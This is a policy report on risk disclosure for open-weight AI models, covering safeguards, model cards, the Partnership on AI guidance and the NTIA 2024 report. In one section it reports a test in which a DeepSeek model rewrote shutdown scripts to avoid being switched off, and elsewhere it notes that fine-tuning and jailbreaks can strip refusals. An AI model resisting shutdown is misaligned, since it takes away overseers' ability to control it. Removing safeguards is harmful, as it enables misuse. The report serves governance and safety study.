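# Voluntary guidance on risk disclosure for open foundation model releases

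## Open-weight models, their safeguards and their release documents

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The organisation that publishes the parameters (the open releaser) normally also publishes documents describing what the model is for, how it performed on tests and what might go wrong with it. Guidance on how much these documents should disclose about risk has mostly been voluntary. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, academics and civil society groups, wrote one set of guidelines. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on open-weight models in 2024, and civil society groups, researchers and developers have also made proposals.

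### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of access

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it, many billions of them in the larger models. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the function and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can then run the model without an account with the developer or a connection to the developer's servers.

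Fine-tuning continues a model's training from its finished weights, using far fewer examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse certain requests. Other people use it to adapt a model to a task such as legal drafting, or to a language that the original training text barely covered. Anyone who modifies a released model in this way is a model adapter, and what they publish is a derivative model. Because the procedure is the same whatever the examples contain, fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing, which causes most of the trouble with safeguards on open-weight models.

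There are several steps between keeping a model private and releasing everything. The table follows the scale in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. Some newer examples come from *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026).

| Level of access | What the user gets | Examples |
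|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | A chat window or similar interface | Midjourney |
| API (programming interface) | The ability to send requests from the user's own software | Claude |
| Fine-tuning API | The ability to fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | The weights themselves, to run and modify anywhere | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM |
| Fully open | Weights plus training data and code | OLMo, Pythia |

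In the first three rows, every request passes through computers that the developer controls, which is no longer the case with open weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Some licences allow nearly any use, while others add acceptable-use rules or require a separate agreement from large businesses, and Lambert notes that courts have not tested much of this. A licence is a legal restraint and does not change the model file.

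Open release has benefits that researchers who work on its risks generally acknowledge. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the world can either build on somebody else's weights or rent access. An organisation that has the weights can keep sensitive data on its own machines. Mozilla gives the examples of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Open weights also help safety research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders could study DeepSeek's R1, a model close to the frontier of its day, because they had the weights. Users give up little performance by choosing open models, which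 Mozilla put about four months behind closed ones in September 2026. The small gap also makes a mistaken release more serious, because the models are more capable.

### Which safeguards survive a download

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* divides technical safeguards into those that are part of the weights and those that sit around the model, and it groups procedural steps such as audits and customer checks separately. The distinction between the two technical kinds matters a great deal once a user holds the weights.

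Filters are programs separate from the model, and are often small models themselves. An input filter blocks user requests that look dangerous, and an output filter does the same with the model's answers. A user of a hosted service has to fool these filters to get past them, but a user with the weights can run the model without them, which Casper and colleagues describe as trivial. Some releasers still publish filters as companions to their models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. These protect only where somebody chooses to switch them on, but publishing them is still worthwhile. They give product developers something ready to install, and the UK AI Security Institute credits such tools with preventing accidents and misuse by unskilled people.

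Refusal training is in the weights, so an open-weight model that nobody has modified will still refuse. Users can get around the training with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose, though hosted models are vulnerable to this too. They can also cheaply remove the refusing behaviour by fine-tuning the model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

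Filtering the training data limits what the model learns rather than restricting its answers. The developer removes texts on biological weapons, for example, before training begins, so the finished model has less to reveal even if someone fine-tunes it later. Of these safeguards, filtering holds up best against a user who has the weights. In joint work by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training.

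Filtering still has limits, and Casper and colleagues list several. It seems to work when it removes a whole field of science, but much less well against simple tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss, the open-weight model family OpenAI released in August 2025, was ineffective. A model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when a user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of hacking, so it is still unclear whether a developer can filter out one use and keep the other.

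Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested an open-weight model with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI, a safety organisation, designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not veto the findings. Guardrails improved the model's robustness to attack by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, with the largest gain for biological risks. In another test, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urges care with results like the shutdown ones, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Still, the model did much worse without the guardrails, and someone who downloads the weights starts without them.

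DeepSeek has since adopted the distinction in its own rules. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company's December 2026 risk policy requires it to assess downloadable models separately from its website and API, and to test every candidate for open release with the service-level safeguards off.

### What a releaser cannot do afterwards

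A company that hosts its own model can reverse a faulty update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a similar flaw had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

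The releaser also loses sight of how people use the model. A company with a hosted service can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts, but requests to a downloaded model never reach the company. The spread of models is also hard for outside researchers to follow because there are so many. Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by late 2026, and developers had built over 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen alone, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

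Others can also alter a model after its release, so the model that does harm may not be the one the releaser tested. Weights often pass through several developers who modify them in different countries. Any of these developers can weaken a safeguard or plant a hidden flaw, which makes it hard to tell who should answer for the result. Modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to evidence that Casper and colleagues cite.

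After an open release, other people have to make safety decisions that a provider hosting its own model would make itself. A company building a product has to decide which filters to add, and a hosting site has to decide whether to carry the model. They did not take part in the testing, and much of what they know about it comes from the releaser's documents. These documents are useful to people who want to use or host the model responsibly, but they will not stop someone who means harm.

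### Model cards, technical reports and their readers

The usual format for such a document is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed as a record of one or two pages. Their card has nine sections:

- model details
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups of people and the conditions across which performance may vary
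- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" was motivated mainly by concern about bias. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial systems for face recognition and criminal justice only after the systems were in use, so the paper calls for results broken down by group. Its two worked examples are a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. None of the card's nine sections is dedicated to how a model behaves after someone alters it. That omission is reasonable in a 2018 proposal written with such classifiers in mind, but it lets a releaser fill in every section without covering altered behavior, which matters most for an open-weight language model.

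Later templates addressed risk more directly. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a release is, recommends that a card cover risks and mitigations alongside evaluation and intended uses, and requires an open licence for the card itself. Developers of large models also tend to write a much longer document, called a technical report or system card. It typically covers the model's architecture, an outline of its training and its benchmark scores, and sometimes its safety tests and their results. Even a long document can lack useful detail. Casper and colleagues complain that cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering used. Without those figures, it is hard to work out why filtering succeeded in one model and failed in another.

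Different readers want different things from these documents. Downstream developers need to know whether a model suits their product and which safeguards are missing. Hosting sites need to identify models that break their content policies, which can be difficult. Researchers want to know how the releaser trained and tested the model so that they can put their own results in context. Mitchell and colleagues write that policymakers can learn from a model card how a system may fail and whom that would affect, and that those affected by its outputs might use the card to seek redress. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), relays the concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads, which is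 some evidence that cards influence choices.

### Three matters of disclosure

Useful risk disclosures for an open-weight release cover residual risk, safety evaluations and how easily the safeguards can be removed. A releaser can be frank about one of these without addressing the others.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied every safeguard. It differs from marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond existing models and tools. For example, Concordia AI concluded that V4 Pro was much safer than its predecessor, but that its weak resistance to deliberate attack could still create risks in use, above all where people run the weights without external guardrails. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek will now publish the weights of its most capable tier of models only if an assessment shows a sufficient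 margin between the residual risk and the company's red lines.

A judgement like that is based on tests called safety evaluations. In the same assessment, V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. How far a reader should trust such a result depends on who ran the test, which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were on, so those details belong in the disclosure too.

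Safeguard removability is how little effort, data, skill and money it takes to undo a model's safeguards after release. For example, a model card could state how many training examples and hours of computing the releaser's own testers needed to stop the model refusing. Getting such figures requires a tampering evaluation, which tests what a model can do after someone has modified it. Switching off the guardrails is not enough. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through an API, without access to the weights, so its results with the guardrails off describe a model without filters but with its refusal training intact. They do not measure how long that training would last against a user trying to remove it.

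## How the Partnership on AI guidance sorts models and assigns duties

Partnership on AI is a non-profit and cannot license or punish anyone, so its guidance applies only to developers who choose to follow it. When it published the first version in 2023, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, called it the first comprehensive guidance for model providers. In the guidance, a model provider is an organisation that trains foundation models, which are large models that other people can adapt to many tasks.

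### Three texts in thirteen months

The work grew out of 2022 meetings of the organisation's steering committee on safety-critical AI. It formally began with a workshop in April 2023 that IBM co-hosted, and more than 40 institutions took part. The website version of Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists fifteen working group members. Eight worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, five for research and policy groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and two for Partnership on AI itself. Nobody on the list came from Hugging Face, Mistral or a Chinese developer, although the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Joining the group did not commit anyone to the result, and according to a note on the page, the text should not be taken as the view of the members or their employers.

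Partnership on AI (2023) launched the draft in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the UK's AI Safety Summit, and invited comments until 15 January 2024. The draft and the website version are both titled *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The draft contains 22 possible guidelines: five on research and development, six on the period before deployment, four on the period after it and seven on the effects on society. They range from internal safety tests to paying data workers more than the local living wage.

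Commenters wanted more detail on the roles of organisations other than the original developer. Partnership on AI and GitHub, the code-hosting company, held a workshop on these roles for open models on 11 April 2024. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) turned the results into a map of the organisations involved and a list of 15 ways to reduce risk. Three checklists followed in November 2024. The one relevant to open weights, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, covers advanced models with open access. The other two cover frontier models that are offered only through a restricted service or kept inside a company.

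The organisation also promised to publish yearly case examples of the guidance in use and to update its categories regularly. As of August 2026, the newest item on its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page was from November 2024.

### The grid and its two levels of practice

On the website, a developer picks one of three model types and a release type, and receives the practices for that combination. *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024) justifies this approach on the grounds that the right mitigations depend on the model's characteristics.

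- Specialised narrow purpose models do one well-defined task and have little potential for harm outside it. The example is music generation.
- Advanced narrow and general purpose models can produce text, images, audio or video that people might mistake for the real thing, or work across many settings. The type also takes in narrow scientific models that could help with an attack. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama are among the examples.
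- Paradigm-shifting or frontier models are general models well ahead of the current state of the art.

The four release types are open access, where the weights are public; restricted access, through an API or hosted service; closed development, where only staff and a few outside testers use the model; and research release, for demonstrations that would need much more work before commercial use. Developers classify their own models. If a model seems to fit two model types, the developer should choose the more capable one. If the release comes in stages, the developer should choose the release type that matches the current stage and return to the grid before the next.

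The number of guidelines that apply to the two most relevant release types is as follows.

| Model type | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 |
| Frontier | None | 22 |

Partnership on AI describes the guidance as more extensive for more capable and more widely available models. The number of guidelines does rise with capability, except in the one combination of model and release type that has none. It is also higher for public releases than for closed development, which has five guidelines for each of the two less capable model types. The number barely changes between restricted and open access, though the practices under the same guideline can differ. For an advanced model, a developer releasing it openly should test whether others could later circumvent its safeguards, while a company offering it through a hosted service should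 verify its users and limit how fast they can send requests.

Most guidelines contain practices at two levels. Baseline practices are "suggested minimum practices to meet the guidance", and recommended practices go beyond the minimum where they apply. A practice's level can depend on the model. For example, prohibiting harmful uses in the licence and giving downstream developers details of the model's intended uses and limitations are recommended practices for specialised open models and baseline practices for advanced ones.

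Some of the baseline practices are too loose to set a minimum. One is to make sure that documentation follows "prevailing industry standards". If most developers publish thin documentation, a developer can meet that standard by doing the same.

The November 2024 checklist does not use the two levels, which makes the minimum harder to find. It uses "should", "can" and "could" instead. Providers *should* filter their training data, but they *can* run internal safety evaluations and *can* supply documentation to downstream developers, both of which are baseline practices on the website. Partnership on AI calls the checklist expanded guidance, so it probably did not intend to downgrade these duties, but a developer looking for the minimum has to go back to the older text.

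### One model in the grid

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the open-weight model that Concordia AI assessed, easily fits the description of an advanced model. It works across many subjects, and it can help a user exploit software vulnerabilities, which the grid's question about cyber attacks covers. Because the release type is open access, the 19 guidelines for advanced open models would apply to DeepSeek.

At the baseline level, DeepSeek would publish a list of "key ingredients" such as computing power, architecture and the approach to training data, along with the model's risks and test results. It would write documentation for downstream developers, give outside researchers controlled access for testing and choose a licence that prohibits harmful uses. After release, it would watch public forums for reports of misuse, open a channel for incident reports and decide in advance when it would stop supporting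 the model. Recommended practices include publishing periodic transparency reports and what it learned from checking the model's effects on human rights.

DeepSeek would also have to consider whether V4 Pro is a frontier model. The website lists four questions, and a yes to any of them makes a model a frontier model. Three are about capabilities, computing power and self-learning well beyond what is current, and are a poor fit for an open model that trails the closed ones. The fourth is whether the provider enables the model to execute commands or act directly in the real world "through released interfaces or applications". V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in Concordia AI's tests, so it can act on a computer when somebody connects it to one. It is less clear whether a company "enables" this by publishing the weights, or whether only the person who connects the model does.

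Partnership on AI's checklist is also ambiguous. It refers to models that show self-learning beyond current AI, "enabling execution of commands online or other direct real-world actions". This description doesn't mention the provider's interfaces, but it could mean that a model needs both properties to count. Depending on how DeepSeek interprets the wording, V4 Pro could fall in a cell with 19 guidelines or one with none.

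### The frontier and open cell

The cell for frontier models with open access contains two short paragraphs and no list of practices. Partnership on AI recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident in their risk management, because such models may have capabilities that nobody has yet tested enough in use. Open access may become viable later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated", but the cell does not specify which safeguards would be adequate or who would judge them. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief, summarises the guidance as recommending against open release for the most capable models. This slightly overstates the guidance, which advises providers to delay open release rather than rule it out permanently.

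A developer that follows the advice to start with restricted access begins in the frontier and restricted cell, where all 22 guidelines apply. Some of them appear in no other cell of the open or restricted columns. One is to produce a "pre-systems card" before development, setting out the planned training data, safety tests and risk management. A further recommended practice is to write a safety case, an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop. When the developer is ready to publish the weights, it should return to the grid for the new stage, but the only advice there is to start with restricted access, which it has already done.

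The guidance gives no disclosure instructions to a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights straight away. Such a developer should presumably do at least as much as the releaser of an advanced open model, since it would be odd for a more capable model to need less documentation. It should probably follow the frontier practices too, because the frontier and restricted list leaves out the test of whether others could circumvent the safeguards after release, while the advanced and open list leaves out the pre-systems card. But Partnership on AI does not ask for this combination, and a developer could just as well conclude that it had rejected the advice and that the rest of the guidance did not apply.

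The guidance lists no practices for the open releases that worried its drafters most, so it sets no minimum for them. One defence of this omission is that a list would look like permission to release. That made some sense in 2023, when the hope was that developers would hold back.

The boundary of the cell also moves, because three of the four questions compare a model with others that exist at the time. A model can therefore drop out of the frontier category without changing. An open-weight model released in late 2026 may be far more capable than any the working group had seen and still fall into the advanced category, because closed models are further ahead.

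A reasonable argument for a relative test is that one more model may add little risk if similar models are already in wide use. But the argument holds only if people can use the existing models as freely as the new one. Someone who cannot get dangerous help from a closed model because of its filters and account checks would gain from a slightly weaker open model without them.

The question about real-world action has the opposite problem. It involves no comparison with other models, and many ordinary assistants now run commands and operate software, so read broadly, it would make most of them frontier models. Partnership on AI meant to keep the categories up to date, but the website still lists Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024, as an example of an advanced model.

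### More steps between closed and open

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make a more detailed proposal for the models that the empty cell covers. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and wrote the paper in July 2025, but it did not appear as a preprint until February 2026. Their principle is that developers should open a model only as far as they have demonstrated is safe.

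Under this proposal, most models could remain fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet people who request their data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, where they cannot copy its weights. If no arrangement is safe enough, the developer should not release the model. The proposal accepts that this could leave most of the world without access to some models.

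Özcan and colleagues argue that the present system is inconsistent. Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, updated in May 2025, scored higher on a general capability index, and anyone could download it. They acknowledge that the index does not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests. A model could score well overall and be less useful for making a weapon, so the comparison shows that the two companies followed different procedures, but not that R1 was equally dangerous.

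The proposal improves on the Partnership on AI cell by giving developers an option between a hosted service and a public download, and by basing its threshold on danger rather than on distance from the state of the art. But the paper contains no numbered tiers or threshold values. The authors leave these to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. In a shorter piece, *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations accepts that applying the medical-database principle to AI would need careful new design. The proposal also doesn't list what to publish at each tier, so it does not fill the disclosure gap.

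Partnership on AI warns in its checklist that weights can leak even from a limited release, such as one restricted to vetted downloads, and a single leaked copy is enough to make a model public. Restraint by one developer also achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model soon afterwards, so Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to agree on common standards.

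### Duties of developers who adapt a model

The October 2023 draft was almost entirely about model providers. It had a table of other participants, including cloud companies, data suppliers and application developers, but it left out model adapters, who fine-tune published weights, and the services that host those weights. Srikumar and colleagues added both, and they explain why with the example of sexual images made without a person's consent. A model provider can screen such material out of its training data, a model adapter can add filters, a hosting service can remove models built to produce it, and an application developer can give users a way to report abuse, whereas one company might do most of this for a closed model.

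The November 2024 checklist assigns each of the 15 mitigations to one or more primary actors, and often to secondary actors, who "should consider, adapt, or support" it. These are the assignments most relevant to disclosure and safeguards.

| Mitigation | Primary actor | Secondary actor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and misuse evaluations | Model providers | Model adapters, application developers |
| Guidance and tools for downstream use | Model providers | Model adapters |
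| Durable safeguards in the model | Model providers | Model adapters |
| Licence prohibiting harmful uses | Model providers | None |
| Safety measures for a particular use | Model adapters, application developers | None |
| Moderation of hosted models | Hosting services | None |

Documentation is therefore only a secondary duty for a model adapter. Under the checklist, it should cover intended uses, limitations, steps to reduce the risk of misuse, and safe ways to build on the model. Partnership on AI wrote that list with providers in mind and treats adapters mainly as its readers. Adapters who take on this duty would presumably cover the same points for the derivative model. The text on external testing is more direct and names adapters among those who can give researchers access and keep records of methods, results and limitations.

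The checklist also suggests that adapters "could seek to preserve or augment" the provider's safeguards, but it has no item on reporting whether they did. An adapter could fine-tune a model for customer service, accidentally weaken its refusals and publish it without mentioning the change, all without clearly failing any item on the list. The next user would learn more from a short statement of what the adapter changed, which safeguards it retested and which original warnings still apply than from another description of intended uses.

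This kind of documentation mainly helps with what Srikumar and colleagues call reckless use, where people cause harm because they are misguided or uninformed. Hosting services are better placed to deal with people who remove safeguards on purpose, at least on their own sites.

### Document checks by hosting services

Hosting services have the most detailed role in checking documentation. In the checklist, Partnership on AI suggests that they could set up a continuing process for models already on the site. Users would report problems through structured forms, and the host would review the documentation that came with the model. It could check four things:

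- whether the documentation is complete and clear about training data, architecture, performance and known limitations or biases
- whether the guidance for downstream users is adequate, including on misuse risks
- whether the documents show that the model went through appropriate testing and risk assessment
- whether the licence is specific enough for the host to act on when somebody asks it to take a model down

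For models that meet certain criteria, the host could make similar checks before upload and publish its checklist. Partnership on AI does not suggest these criteria, which are important because a host could sensibly examine a few hundred powerful or popular models but not every upload to a site the size of Hugging Face. In either version, the host judges the testing from the documents and does not test the model itself, so a developer with weak tests and a well-written card could pass.

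Partnership on AI includes objections alongside its suggestions, and cost comes up repeatedly. Safety testing and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, require staff and computing power. Safety measures for a particular use especially burden small organisations, and monitoring takes continuing effort. Writing documentation costs less than testing, so the cost objection is weaker against a duty to state what an adapter changed or to admit that nobody retested the safeguards.

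Checks before upload also fit badly with iterative development. Software developers often publish early and revise in public, and some groups develop a model openly from the first idea through training. They would spend much of their time waiting if every version needed approval, but an approval of only the first version would soon be out of date. A host could reduce the problem by automatically checking that certain fields are complete and saving human review for major versions.

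The last objection is that reviewing models in advance might make a host a publisher rather than a neutral platform. The checklist says this raises "additional concerns" but does not explain them. Legal responsibility is presumably one, because a host that has approved a model cannot easily claim that it did not know what was in it. Hosts have an obvious interest in this question. GitHub co-organised the workshop behind this work and has some 1.6 million AI-related repositories on its site, according to its *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024). The objection may still be valid, but it applies much less to checking that a card is complete than to judging that a model is safe.

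### Use restrictions in derivative models

The guidance's main tool for influencing how people use an advanced open model after release is a licence that prohibits harmful uses. The checklist includes several reasons to doubt that such licences work. Usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence, its terms may be open to interpretation, and restrictions on use conflict with open-source software norms. Strict terms may also drive users towards less careful developers who impose fewer conditions.

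According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which do not allow for limits on use. About 21% come with a use policy, either in a custom licence or, for Google's Gemma models, alongside one.

Even where the original developer restricts how a model may be used, public evidence of those restrictions tends to disappear as others modify the model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected data on 2.14 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They reconstructed just over a million links between models and those derived from them by fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar methods. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916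 original models with use restrictions through up to ten steps of modification, checking at each step for public evidence of restrictions in the descendant's licence.

The evidence of restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 modification steps. At that rate, about 59% of models would still show the restrictions after one modification, 35% after two and 12% after four. The pattern was broadly similar for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Among models made by merging the weights of several others, 6.6% ended up under a permissive licence when only some of the parent models had restrictions, compared with 4.5% when all of them did.

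Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public evidence which terms applied. The share fell to 38% after one step, at times rose back above half over the next three, and was 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below 20% there. The fall at the first step seems more important in practice, since most derivative models are only a few steps from the original.

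The problem continues when developers build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences on Hugging Face and GitHub, found that licences written specifically for machine learning, which often prohibit uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of moves from a model to an application. Permissive licences, which contain few restrictions, were kept in 95.1% of moves from a dataset to an application.

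Fine-tuning carries a model's abilities into the new weights, but somebody has to copy the licence terms by hand. To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues looked at Python packages, where a machine-readable file normally lists the other packages each one needs. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence with strong conditions on reuse. Their score for licence restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off instead of continuing towards zero. The comparison is suggestive, but GPL conditions differ from bans on harmful use, and the score differs from the one used for models.

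These results cover only publicly visible licence information, and a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model page. The results don't cover safety information. But warnings about risks and weak safeguards usually appear in the same model cards and also depend on people choosing to copy them, so there is little reason to expect them to last longer than licence terms.

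Hosts could improve matters without reading every document. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which models with missing terms inherit them from their parents. It made no difference to the horizon until the host had applied it to at least half of those models, because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better. At 75% enforcement, this moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, though the results varied widely between runs. Part of this gain comes from the simulation's assumption that a model with no clear terms to inherit would be labelled as restricted. A host that did the same would give every model a definite label, but some labels would describe restrictions that no developer had set.

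## The NTIA report and the line between voluntary and required disclosure

Developers can ignore the Partnership on AI guidance without penalty, but a government can make disclosure compulsory. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of whether open-weight models needed their own rules. NTIA, which advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, conducted the study. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. The report's few passages on disclosure are mainly about what the federal government should collect, not what developers should publish.

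### The executive order's definition

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public through NTIA and then report to the President on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has broad training data, many possible uses and at least tens of billions of parameters, and that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

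A model also qualifies if somebody could easily modify it to do these things, and the developer's safeguards do not exempt it. The definition therefore depends on what a model can do without its safeguards. A releaser that has tested only the intact model cannot be sure whether the definition covers that model, and would need a tampering evaluation to find out. NTIA repeats the definition in its glossary but never draws this conclusion.

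The size threshold created a different problem, because a disclosure rule based on the order's definition alone would have missed many of the releases that were already causing harm. NTIA found its clearest evidence of present harm in image generators used to make sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. These models are usually small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million parameters. Size was also becoming a poor guide to ability, as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored higher than Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks. NTIA acknowledges both difficulties and lists ten factors to consider when deciding which models to watch, including training data, versatility and the number of people a model affects.

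### What the commenters asked of releasers

NTIA published its request for public comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 21 February 2024 and accepted comments until 27 March. It counted 332 comments, although Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362. The request included dozens of questions, such as which evaluations could show the risks of publishing weights, whether effective safeguards were possible, and whether hosting services should carry models that fall short of safety standards. NTIA also asked when, if ever, a company should tell its users that its product runs on an open model, but it did not ask what a releaser should disclose about the model's risks.

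Perhaps for that reason, much of the argument was about whether to restrict weights at all. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended against making the weights of high-risk models widely available. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) opposed any restrictions, arguing that they would slow innovation without reducing risk, and compared them to past attempts to control encryption.

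A comment published by Stanford HAI (2024), which 21 scholars from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere signed in a personal capacity, comes closest to proposing a duty to disclose. The scholars suggest that policymakers consider requiring disclosure to both the government and the public, because evidence is scarce. They had reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found a complete analysis of the added risk from open models for only one, child sexual abuse material. They do not list what a developer would have to disclose.

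The same scholars warn against placing heavier burdens on open developers than on well-funded closed ones. A requirement that applied equally to open and closed developers would satisfy both of their concerns, but equal treatment is harder when the requirement is about how easily safeguards can be removed. A duty to report how long refusal training survives fine-tuning would matter most for open weights, and so would fall mainly on open developers. It could also cover closed developers that sell fine-tuning through an API. NTIA cites research in which users removed GPT-4's protections that way.

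Anthony Barrett of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted developers to use staged release. In the passage that NTIA quotes, Barrett says they should begin with secured or structured access and publish weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a long enough period and they have reached "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management". This is very close to the Partnership on AI's advice on frontier models. It is more demanding than a model card because developers have to wait, but in this passage Barrett does not ask them to publish the evidence behind their confidence.

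Meta and Mozilla (2024) wanted NTIA to focus on marginal risk. In its quoted comment, Meta proposed comparing open models with older technologies and with closed models. A developer could follow this advice on assessing risk without publishing the assessment. Mozilla also called on governments to promote and fund research, and in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* it welcomed the report's support for transparency and outside research.

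Two other comments dealt more directly with documentation. Hugging Face said that people can share weights on platforms "with or without documentation". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, said that the level of detail in model cards varies dramatically, which affects how well outsiders can evaluate a model. NTIA put both remarks in its endnotes and made no recommendation about either problem.

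Some commenters argued that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment, as some US courts have held for source code. NTIA also cites a comment by G.S. Hans on possible First Amendment challenges to transparency requirements. A mandatory risk disclosure could therefore face a legal challenge even if the government did not restrict publishing the weights.

### Collect, evaluate and act

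NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It added that banning releases now would prevent much of the research needed to settle the question. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had submitted a comment, called the recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark".

NTIA itself describes a weakness in this position. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence of a serious danger might arrive only after the weights had been released, when nobody could recall them. In response, NTIA proposes a three-step monitoring programme. NTIA's *Recommendations*, the web version of that chapter, assigns all three steps to the federal government.

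In the first step, the government would collect evidence by doing its own research, funding research by others, and encouraging or compelling audits. It would also keep a portfolio of specific risks, each with indicators, thresholds and a set of possible responses. NTIA emphasizes leading indicators, which are signs of what open models will soon be able to do. The main one is what the best closed models can already do.

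The government then evaluates the evidence. It would track what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and an open model matching it. Commenters' estimates ranged from six months to about a year and a half, though Meta said no general estimate was possible. Mozilla's 2026 figure of about four months uses a different method, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an official who waited for a closed model to cross a threshold would now have much less time to respond.

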